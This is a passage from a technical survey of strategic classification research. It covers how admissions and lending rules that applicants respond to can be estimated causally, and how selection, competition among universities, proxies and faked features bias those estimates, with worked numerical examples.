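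For example, two applicants have the same school grades and the same baseline test score, and only school grades affect how well they will do at college. One lives near a good test-preparation course, where a unit of effort adds 2 points to the test score, and the other has no such course. If the rule puts a weight of 0.5 on the test, the first applicant makes one unit of effort and gains 2 test points, which add 1 point to their admission score. The second gains nothing, though both will do equally well at college. With θ* as the rule, the test has no weight and their admission scores are equal.

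The example in the paper has n features, half of them causal. The two applicants are alike except that one can raise each non-causal feature by √n per unit of effort and the other cannot raise them at all. If the rule puts a weight of at least 1/√n on each non-causal feature, each one adds at least 1 to the gap between the applicants' scores, so the n/2 non-causal features together create a gap of at least n/2. With 100 features, two equally qualified applicants can differ by 50 points.

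This gap grows without limit only because the first applicant's ability to change the non-causal features grows with n. If a unit of effort always raised each of these features by 1, the same weights would produce a gap of 1/2 for every n. The example shows that when applicants differ greatly in their ability to change proxies, their scores will reflect that difference under any rule that rewards proxies. It does not show that rules with many features are less fair in general.

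The theorem depends heavily on how similarity is defined. The definition ignores exactly those features that have a coefficient of zero in θ*, and it also leaves out o. Suppose two applicants have identical school records, but one will get lower grades at college because of discrimination there. The definition treats them as similar and θ* gives them the same score, which many people would consider right. But someone who considers applicants similar if they will get the same college grades would object to θ*, because it can give such applicants different scores when their backgrounds differ.

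The ability to improve a causal feature, however, does count as a difference between applicants. In the simulation, advantaged applicants could raise their school grades with less effort. Under θ*, an advantaged applicant would therefore get a higher score than a disadvantaged one who started with the same records, which the definition allows. If Harris and colleagues had compared applicants only on their baseline features, θ* would have failed the test.

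Learning θ* also requires the university to temporarily violate the standard. Most of the random rules reward or penalize proxies, and identical applicants can receive different scores because they were assigned different rules.

### When the rule is not a valid instrument

Even a random rule is not a valid instrument if applicants' responses change a cause of college grades that the university doesn't record. Suppose each unit of test preparation adds 1 to an applicant's test score and, by teaching time management, 0.3 to their college grades. The method would then give the test a coefficient of 0.3. The university might wrongly conclude that applicants who raised their scores by retaking the test until they were lucky would also do better at college.

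Harris and colleagues show with a minimal example that no other method would do better. In it, the outcome is θ*x + βh, where h is hidden and always equal to x. Setting θ* = 1 and β = 1 produces the same outcomes as setting θ* = 2 and β = 0, whatever the university does to x.

The insurer was in this position. Shavit and colleagues could still find its safest rule because doing so requires only the second regression, whose estimate should include the effects of hidden habits. Harris and colleagues describe the two models as special cases of a broader one, in which people have both fixed backgrounds and changeable habits, and θ* again cannot be recovered unless every feature is visible. Real applicants surely have both. A university that suspects its rule changes applicants' habits can still trust its estimate of λ and use it to find the rule that raises college grades the most.

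The instrument also fails if the rule affects who applies. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models this for an employer who screens candidates and then requires those who pass to undergo a trial that takes time and effort. For each group of candidates, the employer publishes the share of those passing the screen who turned out to be qualified. Candidates apply if this share is at least the value of the time and effort the trial takes, measured as a fraction of the value of the job. If that fraction is 0.6, a group with a share of 0.7 applies and a group with a share of 0.5 does not. Horowitz and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the employer's choice of rule can determine, for every group, whether its members apply.

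Suppose rule 1 at the first university discourages applicants with little support at home, so that average home support among applicants is 0.4 higher than under rule 0. Their baseline test scores and college grades are then also 0.4 higher. Although a fair coin assigned the rules, the two groups of applicants are no longer comparable. Test scores differ by 1.4 between the rules and college grades by 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, instead of 0.

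Applicants do seem to react to admissions rules in this way. *Exploring Test-Optional Admissions Policies* (Kye and Wu, 2025) studied a private university in the American Midwest that required test scores from applicants for autumn 2020 and made them optional for autumn 2021. Applications rose from 28,772 to 39,038, while applicants' average school grades and family income fell. An instrument has to be independent of background characteristics such as family income. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025), however, used data from the largest US application platform and found that underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates once tests were optional. Some selective colleges have since brought the requirement back, and BestColleges' *Selective Colleges Reinstate Testing, See Drop in Applications* reports that applications fell by 11 per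 cent at Dartmouth and 12.5 per cent at Yale. These are simple comparisons between years, so other causes may have contributed.

A university could limit the problem by drawing the rule only after people have committed to applying, but while they still have time to study. Rolling admissions make this harder, because if the published rule changes from week to week, an applicant with a strong test score can wait for a week when the test counts for more.

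Past rule changes are riskier still, because universities may have made them for reasons related to their applicants. Harris and colleagues say that their method also works on historical records, but this requires that the old rules were unrelated to the applicants of the time. The Midwestern university changed its rule during the pandemic, which was also disrupting its applicants' schooling, so either could have caused a later change in college grades. Economists who compare the policies of US states face the same difficulty. *Unnatural Experiments?*, which uses workers' compensation as its example, points out that states change their policies in response to local economic and political conditions. An unbiased estimate of a policy's effects may then require researchers to identify and control for those conditions. Likewise, a university that lowers the weight on tests whenever it expects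 a weak year of applicants would have to separate the effect of the rule from that of the weak year.

Like the insurer, the university needs at least one more rule than it has features, and the weights have to vary independently across the rules. Suppose the university with two features had tried only the zero rule and a rule with a weight of 1 on both. Test scores would have risen by 3, school grades by 2 and college grades by 1. The true coefficients, 0 for the test and 0.5 for school grades, fit these results, but so do coefficients of 1/3 for the test and 0 for school grades. More rules would not help if studying were the only thing applicants could do, because the two features would then always rise together. The university also cannot use this method to learn the effect of a feature that nobody can change, such as the school an applicant has already left.

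A university that publishes one admissions rule a year for ten years may have records of 400,000 applicants, but it has only ten observations for separating the effect of the rule from other influences. This is because everyone who applies in a given year also shares the same economy, the same version of the test and the same grading habits among their teachers.

The university sees college grades only for the students it admits, but all of this assumes that it eventually sees them for every applicant. Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2024) prove in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* that this selection alone can invalidate the instrument.

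## Competing universities that see outcomes only for admitted students

Vo and colleagues extend the linear model to competing universities, each of which publishes its own rule and sees college grades only for the students it enrols.

### How selection spoils the instrument

Suppose there are four equally common types of applicant. Home support is either 0 or 2, and so, independently, is the baseline school grade. The baseline test score equals home support. Applicants can raise each feature separately, with M = 1 for both, so each feature rises by exactly its weight in the rule. College grades are

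y = 0.5 × school grade + home support

Each round, the university tosses a coin to choose between a *test rule*, which puts a weight of 1 on the test and 0 on school grades, and a *grades rule*, which reverses the weights. It admits the half of applicants with the highest scores under that rule. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the university already knows that the test has no effect and only wants to learn the effect of school grades.

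Among all applicants, school grades average 1 under the test rule and 2 under the grades rule, and college grades would average 1.5 and 2. Dividing the difference in college grades by the difference in school grades gives 0.5, the correct effect. But the university sees college grades only for the students it admits. The test rule admits everyone with home support. Their school grades average 1, so their college grades average 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The grades rule admits everyone with a baseline school grade of 2, only half of whom have home support. Their school grades are now 3, so their college grades average 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. School grades differ by 2 between the two admitted groups but college grades are the same, so the university concludes that school grades have no effect.

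The coin is independent of home support among applicants but not among admitted students, because the rule determines who is admitted. In a simulation, Vo and colleagues kept the college grades of a quarter of applicants and applied two-stage least squares. The estimate was correct when they chose the quarter at random and biased when they chose the quarter with the highest scores. The error grew as they admitted a smaller share of applicants.

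### One rule for picking and motivating

Selection also changes what a university wants from its rule. The average grade of its students is the sum of their *base performance*, which is what they would have earned without responding to the rule, and the improvement from their effort. The insurer could affect only the improvement, but a university can also raise its average by admitting different people.

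In the example, the test rule admits students with a base performance of 2.5 and improves nobody. The grades rule admits students with a base performance of 2 and improves their college grades by 0.5. Both give an average of 2.5, so a university that cares only about its students' average has no reason to prefer either. It does better with weights of about 0.71 on the test and 0.70 on school grades, which keep the rule's length at 1. The slightly larger weight on the test is enough to admit the same people as the test rule, and the weight on school grades improves their college grades by 0.35. The average rises to 2.85, but students improve less than under the grades rule.

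For the general case, Vo and colleagues assume that base performance is a linear function of the weights, α·θ plus a constant. Let γ be how much applicants care about their score at this university. The best rule of length 1 then points in the direction

α + γMMᵀθ*

The first term selects good students and the second motivates them. If applicants care little about the university, γ is small and the rule mostly selects students rather than motivating them.

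The linear assumption can't hold exactly if a university admits by rank and everyone responds alike, because doubling all the weights would leave the ranking, and therefore base performance, unchanged. Vo and colleagues treat linearity as an approximation, and base performance in their simulations was not fully linear.

They suggest that a regulator could require θ·MMᵀθ* to be positive, so that no university's rule lowers its students' outcomes. The test rule would fail this requirement, but the compromise would meet it. A stricter condition is that α be a positive multiple of MMᵀθ*, in which case the rule that picks the best students also motivates them most. A regulator could check this condition but would struggle to impose it, because α depends on who applies as well as on how the university selects.

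### What applicants lose

The weights that are best for the university generally differ from θ*, so its scores don't reflect the features' true effects. Take an applicant with no home support and a baseline school grade of 2. A university using the causal coefficients would admit this applicant, but one using the compromise rule would prefer someone with home support and a baseline school grade of 0. Vo and colleagues call this loss of admission chances unjust and attribute it to incorrect predictions.

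The compromise rule forecasts better than the causal coefficients here, though. Before either applicant responds to the rule, the rejected one would earn a college grade of 1 and the admitted one a grade of 2. The causal coefficients rank the two in the wrong order because they leave out home support. The complaint against the compromise rule is better stated as a claim about fairness, that a university should not reward people for their background.

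Vo and colleagues also bound the share of applicants whose chance of admission falls by a large amount. Besides the stricter condition, they assume that θ* has length at most 1, that baseline features are independent and normal with equal variance, and that an extra point of score raises the chance of admission by at most a fixed amount. For example, if that amount is 40 percentage points, the variance is 1, M is the identity matrix, γ is 1 and θ* is (0, 0.5), then the best rule is (0, 1). Under that rule, at most 0.6 per cent of applicants have a chance of admission more than 20 percentage points lower than under θ*.

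Much of this protection comes from effort. The best rule leads everyone to raise their score by 0.75 more than θ* would, which the bound treats as improving everyone's chances. But when the number of places is fixed, a rise shared by all applicants helps none of them. Excluding this shared rise, the bound is 16 per cent. Sahoo and Wager (2025), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, assume such a limit and point out that the resulting competition makes the best policy harder to estimate.

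### Rescaling the weights

A university that wants to know θ* can still vary its rule if it keeps admitting the same kind of people. Vo and colleagues do this by multiplying all the weights by the same positive number. If everyone responds in the same way and the university admits by rank, the order of applicants and the average home support of those admitted stay the same.

In the example, suppose the university raises the weight on school grades from 1 to 3 and keeps the weight on the test at 0. Under both rules, it admits the applicants with a baseline school grade of 2. Their school grades rise from 3 to 5 and their college grades from 2.5 to 3.5, which gives the correct effect of 0.5.

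Each such pair of rounds yields one equation, in which the change in students' average outcome equals the change in their average features multiplied by θ*. Vo and colleagues propose an estimator, *mean-shift linear regression*, that regresses the outcome changes on the feature changes over many pairs. It needs at least one pair per feature, and each pair must shift the average features in a different direction. Ten features therefore take at least twenty rules, compared with eleven if there were no selection.

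When universities compete, one of them can misestimate the effect of school grades on college grades even if it admits the same people in both rounds. Suppose applicants respond to the sum of both universities' weights, and those with two offers choose at random. Between the two rounds, university A raises its weight on school grades from 1 to 2, and university B happens to switch from the test rule to the grades rule. In the first round, B takes half of A's admitted applicants with home support and none of the others. In the second, it takes half of each group. Average home support among A's students therefore rises from 0.67 to 1, although A admitted the same people. Their school grades rise by 2 and their college grades by 1.33, so A estimates the effect as 0.67 instead of 0.5.

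Vo and colleagues therefore propose a *cooperative protocol*. In the same pair of rounds, every university admits by rank and multiplies its weights by a positive number, which may differ between universities. If B had doubled its weight on the test instead of switching rules, A's estimate would have been exactly 0.5. The protocol also requires all applicants to rate the universities alike and to choose among offers based only on which offers they have.

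### The simulations

Vo and colleagues tested this on artificial applicants much like those in Harris and colleagues' simulation, with similar causal effects. Each round had 1,000 applicants, and each university admitted the top half by score.

With one university, ordinary regression and two-stage least squares gave biased estimates of the causal coefficients, while mean-shift regression approached the true values over 100 rounds. With two universities, the estimated effect of school grades was biased when the universities rescaled their weights in different rounds, but not when they rescaled in the same rounds. In another simulation, two universities coordinated and a third at first did not. Once the third joined, its estimate became much more accurate, and the other two universities' estimates also improved.

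The gains from using the best rule were small. A single university's students averaged 2.530 under its estimated best rule and 2.511 under the estimated causal coefficients, with standard errors of 0.006. Ordinary regression weights, which are biased, also gave 2.511, so the causal coefficients did no better for this purpose. With two universities, the best rule did better by 0.014 to 0.023 whatever the rival did, but the standard errors were about 0.028, so these results give little support to the claim that the rule is best against every rival.

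### If applicants respond differently

The protocol depends heavily on everyone responding alike. Suppose that applicants with home support gain two points of school grade per unit of effort, while the others gain one. Those with home support also make twice the effort, so their school grades rise four times as much. The university raises the weight on school grades from 0.5 to 1, as the protocol allows. At 0.5 it still admits the applicants with a baseline grade of 2, but at 1 those with home support overtake the rest and take every place. The estimated effect is 1.07, more than twice the true effect. The ordinary instrument would have handled such differences if the university had seen everyone's outcomes.

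Vo and colleagues tested their method when the effort conversion matrix varied between applicants and when the relation between effort and features was non-linear. It performed worse in both cases, but no worse than the alternatives. This is limited reassurance, because selection already biases the alternatives. Non-linear effects of the features would be another problem. If an extra point of school grade matters less for strong students than for weak ones, the method measures its effect only among the students a university admits.

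When some people can respond to a rule more than others, a decision maker can make mistakes even if it knows all the causal effects. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* considers a programme that admits people whose predicted benefit exceeds a threshold, where applicants can inflate the prediction without changing the benefit. If everyone can inflate it by 0.35, a threshold of 0.35 admits exactly the people who benefit. But if one group can inflate it by 0.90 and another by only 0.35, no common threshold does this. A threshold of 0.90 keeps out everyone the programme would harm, but it also excludes members of the second group whose benefit is below 0.55. Separate thresholds for the two groups would solve this, if the decision maker is allowed to use them.

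### Why rivals might not cooperate

A university that joins the protocol cannot change the relative weights of its features between the two rounds of a pair. If each round lasts a year, the protocol takes four years for two features and twenty years for ten. The university must also try rules that it would not otherwise choose. An agreement among competitors about how they select students could also raise questions of competition law.

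In return, the university learns the causal coefficients θ*, which it doesn't need for its own purposes. Vo and colleagues note that it can find its best rule by regressing its students' average grades on its own weights while its rivals keep theirs fixed. The coefficients matter mainly to the regulator, who has to check whether rules treat applicants well. Better estimates therefore give universities little incentive to join, and a single university that stays out makes everyone's estimates worse. Vo and colleagues conclude that the scheme needs a benevolent regulator.

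There may be a stronger case for coordination than the one they make. They assume that a rival's rule adds a fixed amount to a university's base performance, whatever rule the university uses. Each university then has one best rule, regardless of its rivals' rules. The assumption fails in the example with universities A and B. If each can use only the test rule or the grades rule, A's students earn the following averages.

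| A's rule | B uses the test rule | B uses the grades rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test rule | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Grades rule | 2.17 | 3.00 |

Universities A and B each do best by copying the other's rule. If both start with the test rule, neither gains by switching alone, although both would have better students if they switched together. A regulator could then help them, without knowing any causal coefficients, by getting them to switch at the same time.

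### What a university can do alone

Other researchers have looked for remedies that need no agreement with rivals. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a single decision maker that retrains on the people it accepts. In their smallest example, a feature equals 1 for one borrower in ten and −1 for the rest, and all borrowers would repay. The lender accepts only borrowers with a positive score. All of them repay, so retraining pushes the feature's weight to the highest value allowed. With data on everyone, the lender would have chosen the lowest, 0. Selection alone causes this error, because nobody in the example responds to the rule.

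Their remedy is to assume the worst about rejected people, within limits. If the chance of repayment differs by at most a known amount between similar people, the records of accepted borrowers limit how likely or unlikely rejected applicants could have been to repay. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, these limits narrowed to an average of 0.16 to 0.24 for rejected applicants. The resulting rule came closer than the alternatives to the rule a fully informed lender would reach by retraining. That target rule is stable, but it need not contain the causal coefficients. Valdrighi and colleagues also note that a lender with a strict cutoff can't learn the maximum difference between similar people from accepted borrowers alone.

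*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) determines exactly how accurate and fair a rule could be, but only under two assumptions. Among people with the same records, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and everyone must have some chance of selection. A university that reads essays may violate the first, and one with a strict cutoff violates the second. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, instead show how the possible bias depends on how strongly unrecorded factors affect selection and the outcome. A university could then report how strong these factors would have to be to overturn its estimate.

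The simulation with a random quarter of applicants suggests a simpler method. A university could fill some places by lottery and estimate the causal coefficients from those students alone. Rivals would still affect the estimates, because some lottery winners would have other offers, and who had them would depend on the rivals' rules and on how applicants had responded.

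## A bank's loan classifier: when to use only causal features

A bank usually approves or refuses loans using a fixed cutoff. Applicants above the cutoff have no reason to change anything, and those far below it would have to spend more than a loan is worth to them. Only applicants a little below the cutoff adapt, and they do just enough to reach it.

Suppose the bank records income and education. A higher income helps people repay. Education predicts repayment only because people from better-off families tend to have both more schooling and relatives who will cover a missed payment. The bank doesn't record this family support, so education tells it something useful. If the bank drops education, it will misjudge more of the applicants in its records. If it keeps education, future applicants may collect certificates that do nothing to help them repay. (Rewarding a proxy can bring improvement,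 as it did when rewarding contributions led applicants to practise, but we assume here that it doesn't.)

### When outcomes move with the features

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld ask how to make the fewest wrong decisions after people have responded to the rule, whether or not their responses improve anything. They distinguish causal features, such as income, from proxies, or "non-causal features", such as education. Unobserved variables, such as family support, explain why the proxies predict the outcome. Applicants can change both kinds of features but not the unobserved variables.

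Suppose the bank uses only education, which has three levels with equally many people at each. People at levels 1, 2 and 3 repay 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time, and the bank requires level 3. If everyone at the lower levels finds it worthwhile to reach level 3, but doing so doesn't change whether they repay, people at level 3 will repay only 50 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that when features change but outcomes don't, old records are enough to find the best rule, provided the bank knows what the changes cost applicants. The bank can work out who will change their education and average their old outcomes.

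If the bank uses only income, and income is independent of family support, someone who raises their income from 20,000 to 30,000 becomes as likely to repay as people who already earned 30,000. The relation between income and repayment in the old records then stays valid, and only the number of people at each income changes. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The bank may still have few records of people at the incomes that applicants move to.

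Independence is a strong assumption, because family support often helps people earn more. Suppose 60 per cent of people earning 30,000 have support, but only 20 per cent of those earning 20,000 do. People earning 30,000 repay 90 per cent of the time with support and 50 per cent without it. The repayment rate in the records for that income is then 74 per cent, but people who have just moved up from 20,000 will repay only 58 per cent of the time. A bank that uses only causal features can still overestimate how often these people will repay.

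A bank that uses both features has to deal with both kinds of shift. Repayment now depends on an applicant's new income but on their *original* education, which was the better sign of family support. The learning algorithm that Horowitz and Rosenfeld propose follows from this:

1. Fit a model of repayment to the old records, using income and education.
2. For each candidate rule, work out how each person in the records would respond, and predict their repayment from their new income and original education.
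3. Publish the rule that makes the fewest errors against these predictions.
4. Collect the new outcomes, estimate what each applicant's education was before they responded, and refit the model.

An optional term favours rules that lead people to feature combinations that are rare in the records, so that the bank learns what happens in those cases.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested the algorithm on public card fraud and spam data, with simulated responses and outcomes. On the fraud data, after people responded, an ordinary classifier was right 66.7 per cent of the time, a method that treats every response as gaming 78.4 per cent, and their algorithm, over ten rounds, 87.8 per cent. The algorithm achieved this accuracy by getting people to make burdensome changes. The average person's benefit minus the burden of changing fell from 0.25 under the ordinary classifier to −0.65, on a scale from −1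 to 1.

In the spam test, one causal feature was altered so that it helped only up to a point and did harm beyond it. The method that treats every response as gaming had a predicted accuracy of 91.2 per cent but an actual accuracy of only 84.0 per cent, because it led people to move that feature past the point where it helped. The new algorithm's actual accuracy was 92.7 per cent.

Two further results count against dropping proxies. A version that retrained on causal features alone improved much less over the rounds. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled some causal features as non-causal and vice versa, accuracy fell slowly, but it fell quickly when they discarded the same features. However, the simulations gave the algorithm the true costs of changing each feature, which a bank would have to estimate.

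### A demanding cutoff on income alone

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which a bank can drop education from its classifier and lose nothing. In the paper's causal graph, income affects repayment, education affects no other variable, and a hidden factor, such as socioeconomic status, affects both education and repayment.

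Their simplest example can be restated in terms of incomes. Incomes are spread evenly between 10,000 and 50,000, and half of the applicants at every income level have family support. Applicants with support repay if they earn at least 20,000, and those without it repay if they earn at least 30,000. So nobody earning less than 20,000 repays, and everybody earning 30,000 or more does. The incomes in between form the *ambiguous region*, where repayment depends on family support, which is hidden from the bank.

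Before anyone responds to the rule, any income cutoff in this region misjudges 12.5 per cent of applicants. The best linear rule that also uses education, which is higher on average among people with support, misjudges 7.7 per cent.

Now suppose applicants are willing to raise their income by up to 10,000 to get a loan, and the bank sets the cutoff at 30,000. Everyone who started in the ambiguous region moves up to 30,000 and then repays, with or without support. Those who started below 20,000 aren't willing to raise their income enough to reach the cutoff, and the bank rightly refuses them, so it makes no errors. If applicants are willing to raise their income by more than 10,000, some of those who started below 20,000 will also reach 30,000 and repay, so the bank still makes no errors.

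The rule that was best before anyone responded now misclassifies 16 per cent of applicants. In this example nobody changes their education, because raising income is an easier way to gain points. Most of the errors arise because the rule sets a lower income cutoff for well-educated applicants. Those without family support raise their income only to that cutoff, which is less than they need to repay the loan.

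Theorem 4.6 generalizes the example to several causal features. It assumes that the causal features and the hidden factor together determine the outcome exactly, and that increasing a causal feature never worsens the outcome, whatever the hidden factor. It also assumes that everyone in the ambiguous region is within some finite distance of a point where a good outcome is certain, and that applicants are limited only by the total distance they can move. Under these assumptions, a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors whenever applicants can move at least far enough to cross the region at its widest.

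The bank achieves this by being stricter than its records seem to justify. A quarter of all applicants have to raise their income, and half of these would have repaid anyway. The result depends on how far applicants can raise their income. If they are willing to raise it by only 4,000, the 30,000 cutoff wrongly refuses 7.5 per cent of applicants, while the best linear rule that uses education misjudges 6.3 per cent. Góis and colleagues calculate that education stops being useful in this example once applicants can raise their income by about 6,700, a third of the range between the middle and the top income.

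They found a similar pattern in simulations with normally distributed features. As applicants' budgets grew, the best linear rule gave less weight to the proxy, and eventually none. When budgets were larger than the bank had planned for, rules that used the proxy made more errors, while the causal rule stayed accurate. Results were similar in a test that used real applicants' incomes and ages from a public credit dataset. Age was the proxy, and the researchers simulated the hidden factor and repayment. No real borrowers responded to a rule in either test.

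### What the bank loses by dropping a predictor

In practice, no income level guarantees repayment. For this case, Góis and colleagues divide a rule's expected error into three parts: chance that nobody could predict, the *incomplete information error* from not knowing the hidden factor, and the *transfer error* from using a rule fitted to old data after people have responded. The insurer's prediction risk was similarly split into error that was there from the start and error that the responses caused.

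The error measure is log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Take applicants who all have the same income, half of them with family support. Those with support repay 90 per cent of the time, and those without it repay 50 per cent of the time. Certificate holders make up 80 per cent of the applicants with support and 20 per cent of the others. The bank's records therefore show that 82 per cent of certificate holders repay, compared with 58 per cent of the rest and 70 per cent overall. Now suppose the bank rewards certificates and everyone gets one.

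| Rule | Chance | Incomplete information | Transfer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only, before and after | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Income and education, before | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Income and education, after | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

Before applicants respond to the classifier, using education as a feature reduces the total error from 0.61 to 0.58. After they respond, the certificate no longer distinguishes between them. The bank expects 82 per cent of applicants to repay when only 70 per cent will, and it would have done better to leave education out of the classifier.

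Góis and colleagues prove that the income-only rule has no transfer error, provided income is independent of the hidden factor. The information lost by using only income cannot exceed the entropy of the hidden factor, which is 0.69 if half of the people have the factor. The transfer error from using education has no such limit. If the records had led the bank to forecast 99.9 per cent repayment for certificate holders, each default would have a log loss of 6.9 instead of 1.7.

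This overstates a lender's case for using causal features. Log loss can grow without limit when a forecast is overconfident, but a bank cannot lose more on a loan than it is owed. The comparison also assumes that the bank keeps its old rule. If it refits the rule after everyone has a certificate, it will forecast 70 per cent for every applicant, and its error will be 0.61, the same as with income alone. The new rule gives nobody a reason to get a certificate, so certificates may become informative again among later applicants, and the bank may be tempted to reward certificates again.

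In simulations, when the proxy was much easier to change than the causal feature, a rule that used the proxy did far worse than a causal rule after people responded. When the proxy was harder to change, including it gave a small advantage. A bank therefore has most reason to drop a proxy that is easy to change, especially if it will take years to see who defaults. It has little reason to drop one that applicants can hardly change, such as age.

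### Whether applicants gain from a stricter rule

A bank that anticipates responses usually approves fewer people. Góis and colleagues prove that this makes applicants worse off on average if approval is all they care about, at least when the bank can choose from a wide range of rules and cares only about accuracy. They then also account for the harm a default does to the borrower, who may lose a home bought with the loan.

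Suppose applicants in the income example are willing to raise their income by 10,000, and the bank switches to the 30,000 cutoff from the rule that was best before applicants responded. Approvals would fall from 87 to 75 per cent of applicants, and applicants would spend slightly more effort on average, but the share who get a loan and then default would fall from 16 per cent to zero. The switch leaves applicants better off on average if a default costs them at least about 85 per cent of what approval is worth, so they can gain even when a loan that ends in default is worth slightly more to them than a refusal.

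In general, applicants gain if the harm of one default exceeds

(extra effort + value of the approvals lost) / share of applicants spared a default

with the effort and the lost approvals averaged over all applicants. The average hides the losers. Someone whom the old rule would have approved, and who cannot reach 30,000, gets no loan. The applicants in the model also choose their responses as if default didn't matter, although the calculation counts it afterwards. The result is therefore about whether the bank's rule protects people from loans that they would accept and be unable to repay.

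### Assuming that the records still hold

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, let outcomes change without sorting features into causal features and proxies. They assume that the relation between features and outcomes in the old records still holds after people change their features, so an applicant who changes features takes on the repayment chance of people who already had the new ones. They also assume that this chance rises with a weighted sum of the features, with no negative weights.

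With a single score, this gives three cutoffs. The *ordinary* cutoff is best if nobody responds, the *gaming-only* cutoff is best if responses never change outcomes, and the *improvement-aware* cutoff is best if responses change outcomes in line with the records. Suppose credit scores are spread evenly from 400 to 800, and the chance of repayment follows a logistic curve, reaching 50 per cent at 600, 73 per cent at 650 and 88 per cent at 700. Suppose also that applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 100 points. The table gives the share of applicants misclassified under each cutoff.

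| Cutoff | If added points raise repayment as in the records | If added points change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 600 | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Improvement-aware, 684 | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| Gaming-only, 700 | 12.8% | 16.9% |

The gaming-only cutoff is 100 points above the ordinary one, so that only people who started at 600 or more reach it. The improvement-aware cutoff can be a little lower, because people who start below 600 and reach it become better borrowers in the process.

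Shrivastava and colleagues state that the cutoffs always come in this order if the chance of repayment rises with the score. The ordinary cutoff is never above the improvement-aware one, but the improvement-aware cutoff can be above the gaming-only one where repayment rises more and more steeply. For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance of repayment is the square of the score and applicants can add 0.2 to their scores, then the ordinary cutoff is 0.71, the gaming-only cutoff is 0.91 and the improvement-aware cutoff is 0.92. The bank gains by setting the cutoff above the gaming-only level because applicants who improve to meet the higher cutoff become much more likely to repay.

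Their advice for a bank that can't estimate the relation well is sounder. They prove that, under their assumptions, the gaming-only rule makes no more errors than the ordinary one. With a single score, its higher cutoff reduces errors in two groups. People who started between the two cutoffs now have to move up, which makes them more likely to repay. People who started up to 100 points below the ordinary cutoff would have moved up to it and repaid half of the time. The bank now refuses them and is wrong less than half of the time. The table shows that the gaming-only cutoff is also the best of the three if added points don't affect repayment.

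The paper's learning guarantee first assumes that the bank knows the true chance of repayment for every combination of features. With d features and n past applicants, the rule that does best on the sample then comes within a margin of the best linear rule, and the margin shrinks roughly as √(d/n). If the bank has to estimate the chances of repayment, the guarantee gains a term proportional to the largest error in the estimate at any point that applicants might move to, including points where the bank has no records.

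Shrivastava and colleagues tested their method on four real datasets and a synthetic one. On home-equity credit data from FICO, the company behind a widely used US credit score, the method misclassified 22.0 per cent of applicants after they responded, compared with 32.5 per cent for a gaming-only method and 38.9 per cent for an ordinary classifier. Their method had the lowest error on four of the five datasets. But the datasets contain no outcomes for people who changed their features, so the researchers drew these outcomes at random from the relation they had estimated. The results therefore show how well the method works if its main assumption is true, which these tests cannot check.

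That assumption supplies the causal knowledge that the other papers have to find or take from elsewhere. In the hiring case, the same records could have come from a world where contributions build skill or one where they don't. Assuming that the relation in the records still holds after people respond means assuming, without evidence, that contributions build skill.

Education is an example of what can go wrong. In the records above, 58 per cent of people without a certificate repay, compared with 82 per cent of those with one. Under the paper's assumption, getting a certificate raises a person's chance of repaying from 58 to 82 per cent, but if education is only a proxy, that chance stays at 58 per cent.

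The error would also be concentrated on the feature that is easiest to game. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the effort a change takes is proportional to its size, so applicants, like the ones who padded their contributions, put all of their effort into the easiest way to gain points. If certificates are easy to get and the bank rewards them as if they caused repayment, everyone who responds will get a certificate and nobody will raise their income. The paper leaves causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.

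### Faked income and audited claims

Applicants can game even a causal feature if they can fake it. If the applicants in the income example exaggerated their earnings instead of raising them, the 30,000 cutoff would again misclassify 12.5 per cent of applicants, all of them people without family support who would get a loan and default.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies applicants who can either manipulate a score or improve it honestly. Improvement costs more but usually adds more points, and both have uncertain results. Suppose approval is worth 1. Manipulation costs 0.2 and adds 0 to 10 points, improvement costs 0.5 and adds 10 to 20, and every amount within each range is equally likely. An applicant 2 points short will manipulate, because that gains them 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 from improving. Applicants between 3 and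 15 points short do better by improving, and those further away do nothing.

The people closest to the cutoff are therefore the most likely to cheat. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove, under several conditions on how scores and gains are distributed, that a firm that anticipates these choices sets a higher cutoff than one that doesn't. When improvement is easy enough to be worthwhile, the higher cutoff makes unqualified applicants improve more and manipulate less, but it also makes qualified applicants, who now fall short, manipulate more. When improvement is too hard to be worthwhile, everyone who responds manipulates, and moving the cutoff doesn't change that. So before relying on a causal feature, a bank needs to know how hard it is to fake as well as how hard it is to improve.

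The bank can also raise the cost of faking with audits. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) has the decision maker choose audits along with the rule. In its example, a lender scores income, a credential and self-reported assets. Applicants can raise or fake their income, but they can only earn the credential and only fake the assets. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant. A faker who gets caught loses the approval and takes a penalty of 1, and so ends up 2 worse off than one who doesn't. The least costly honest way to reach the cutoff is to earn the credential, which costs 0.6. Faking income costs 0.3 and faking assets costs 0.2.

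If the lender detects 5 per cent of fakes, the risk adds 0.1 to the price of each fake, and the applicant invents assets at a total price of 0.3. If it detects 40 per cent, the risk adds 0.8, and the same applicant earns the credential instead. A detection rate of 20 per cent is already enough to remove the advantage of faking assets, which saves 0.4 compared with earning the credential before the risk is added. For income, 15 per cent is enough.

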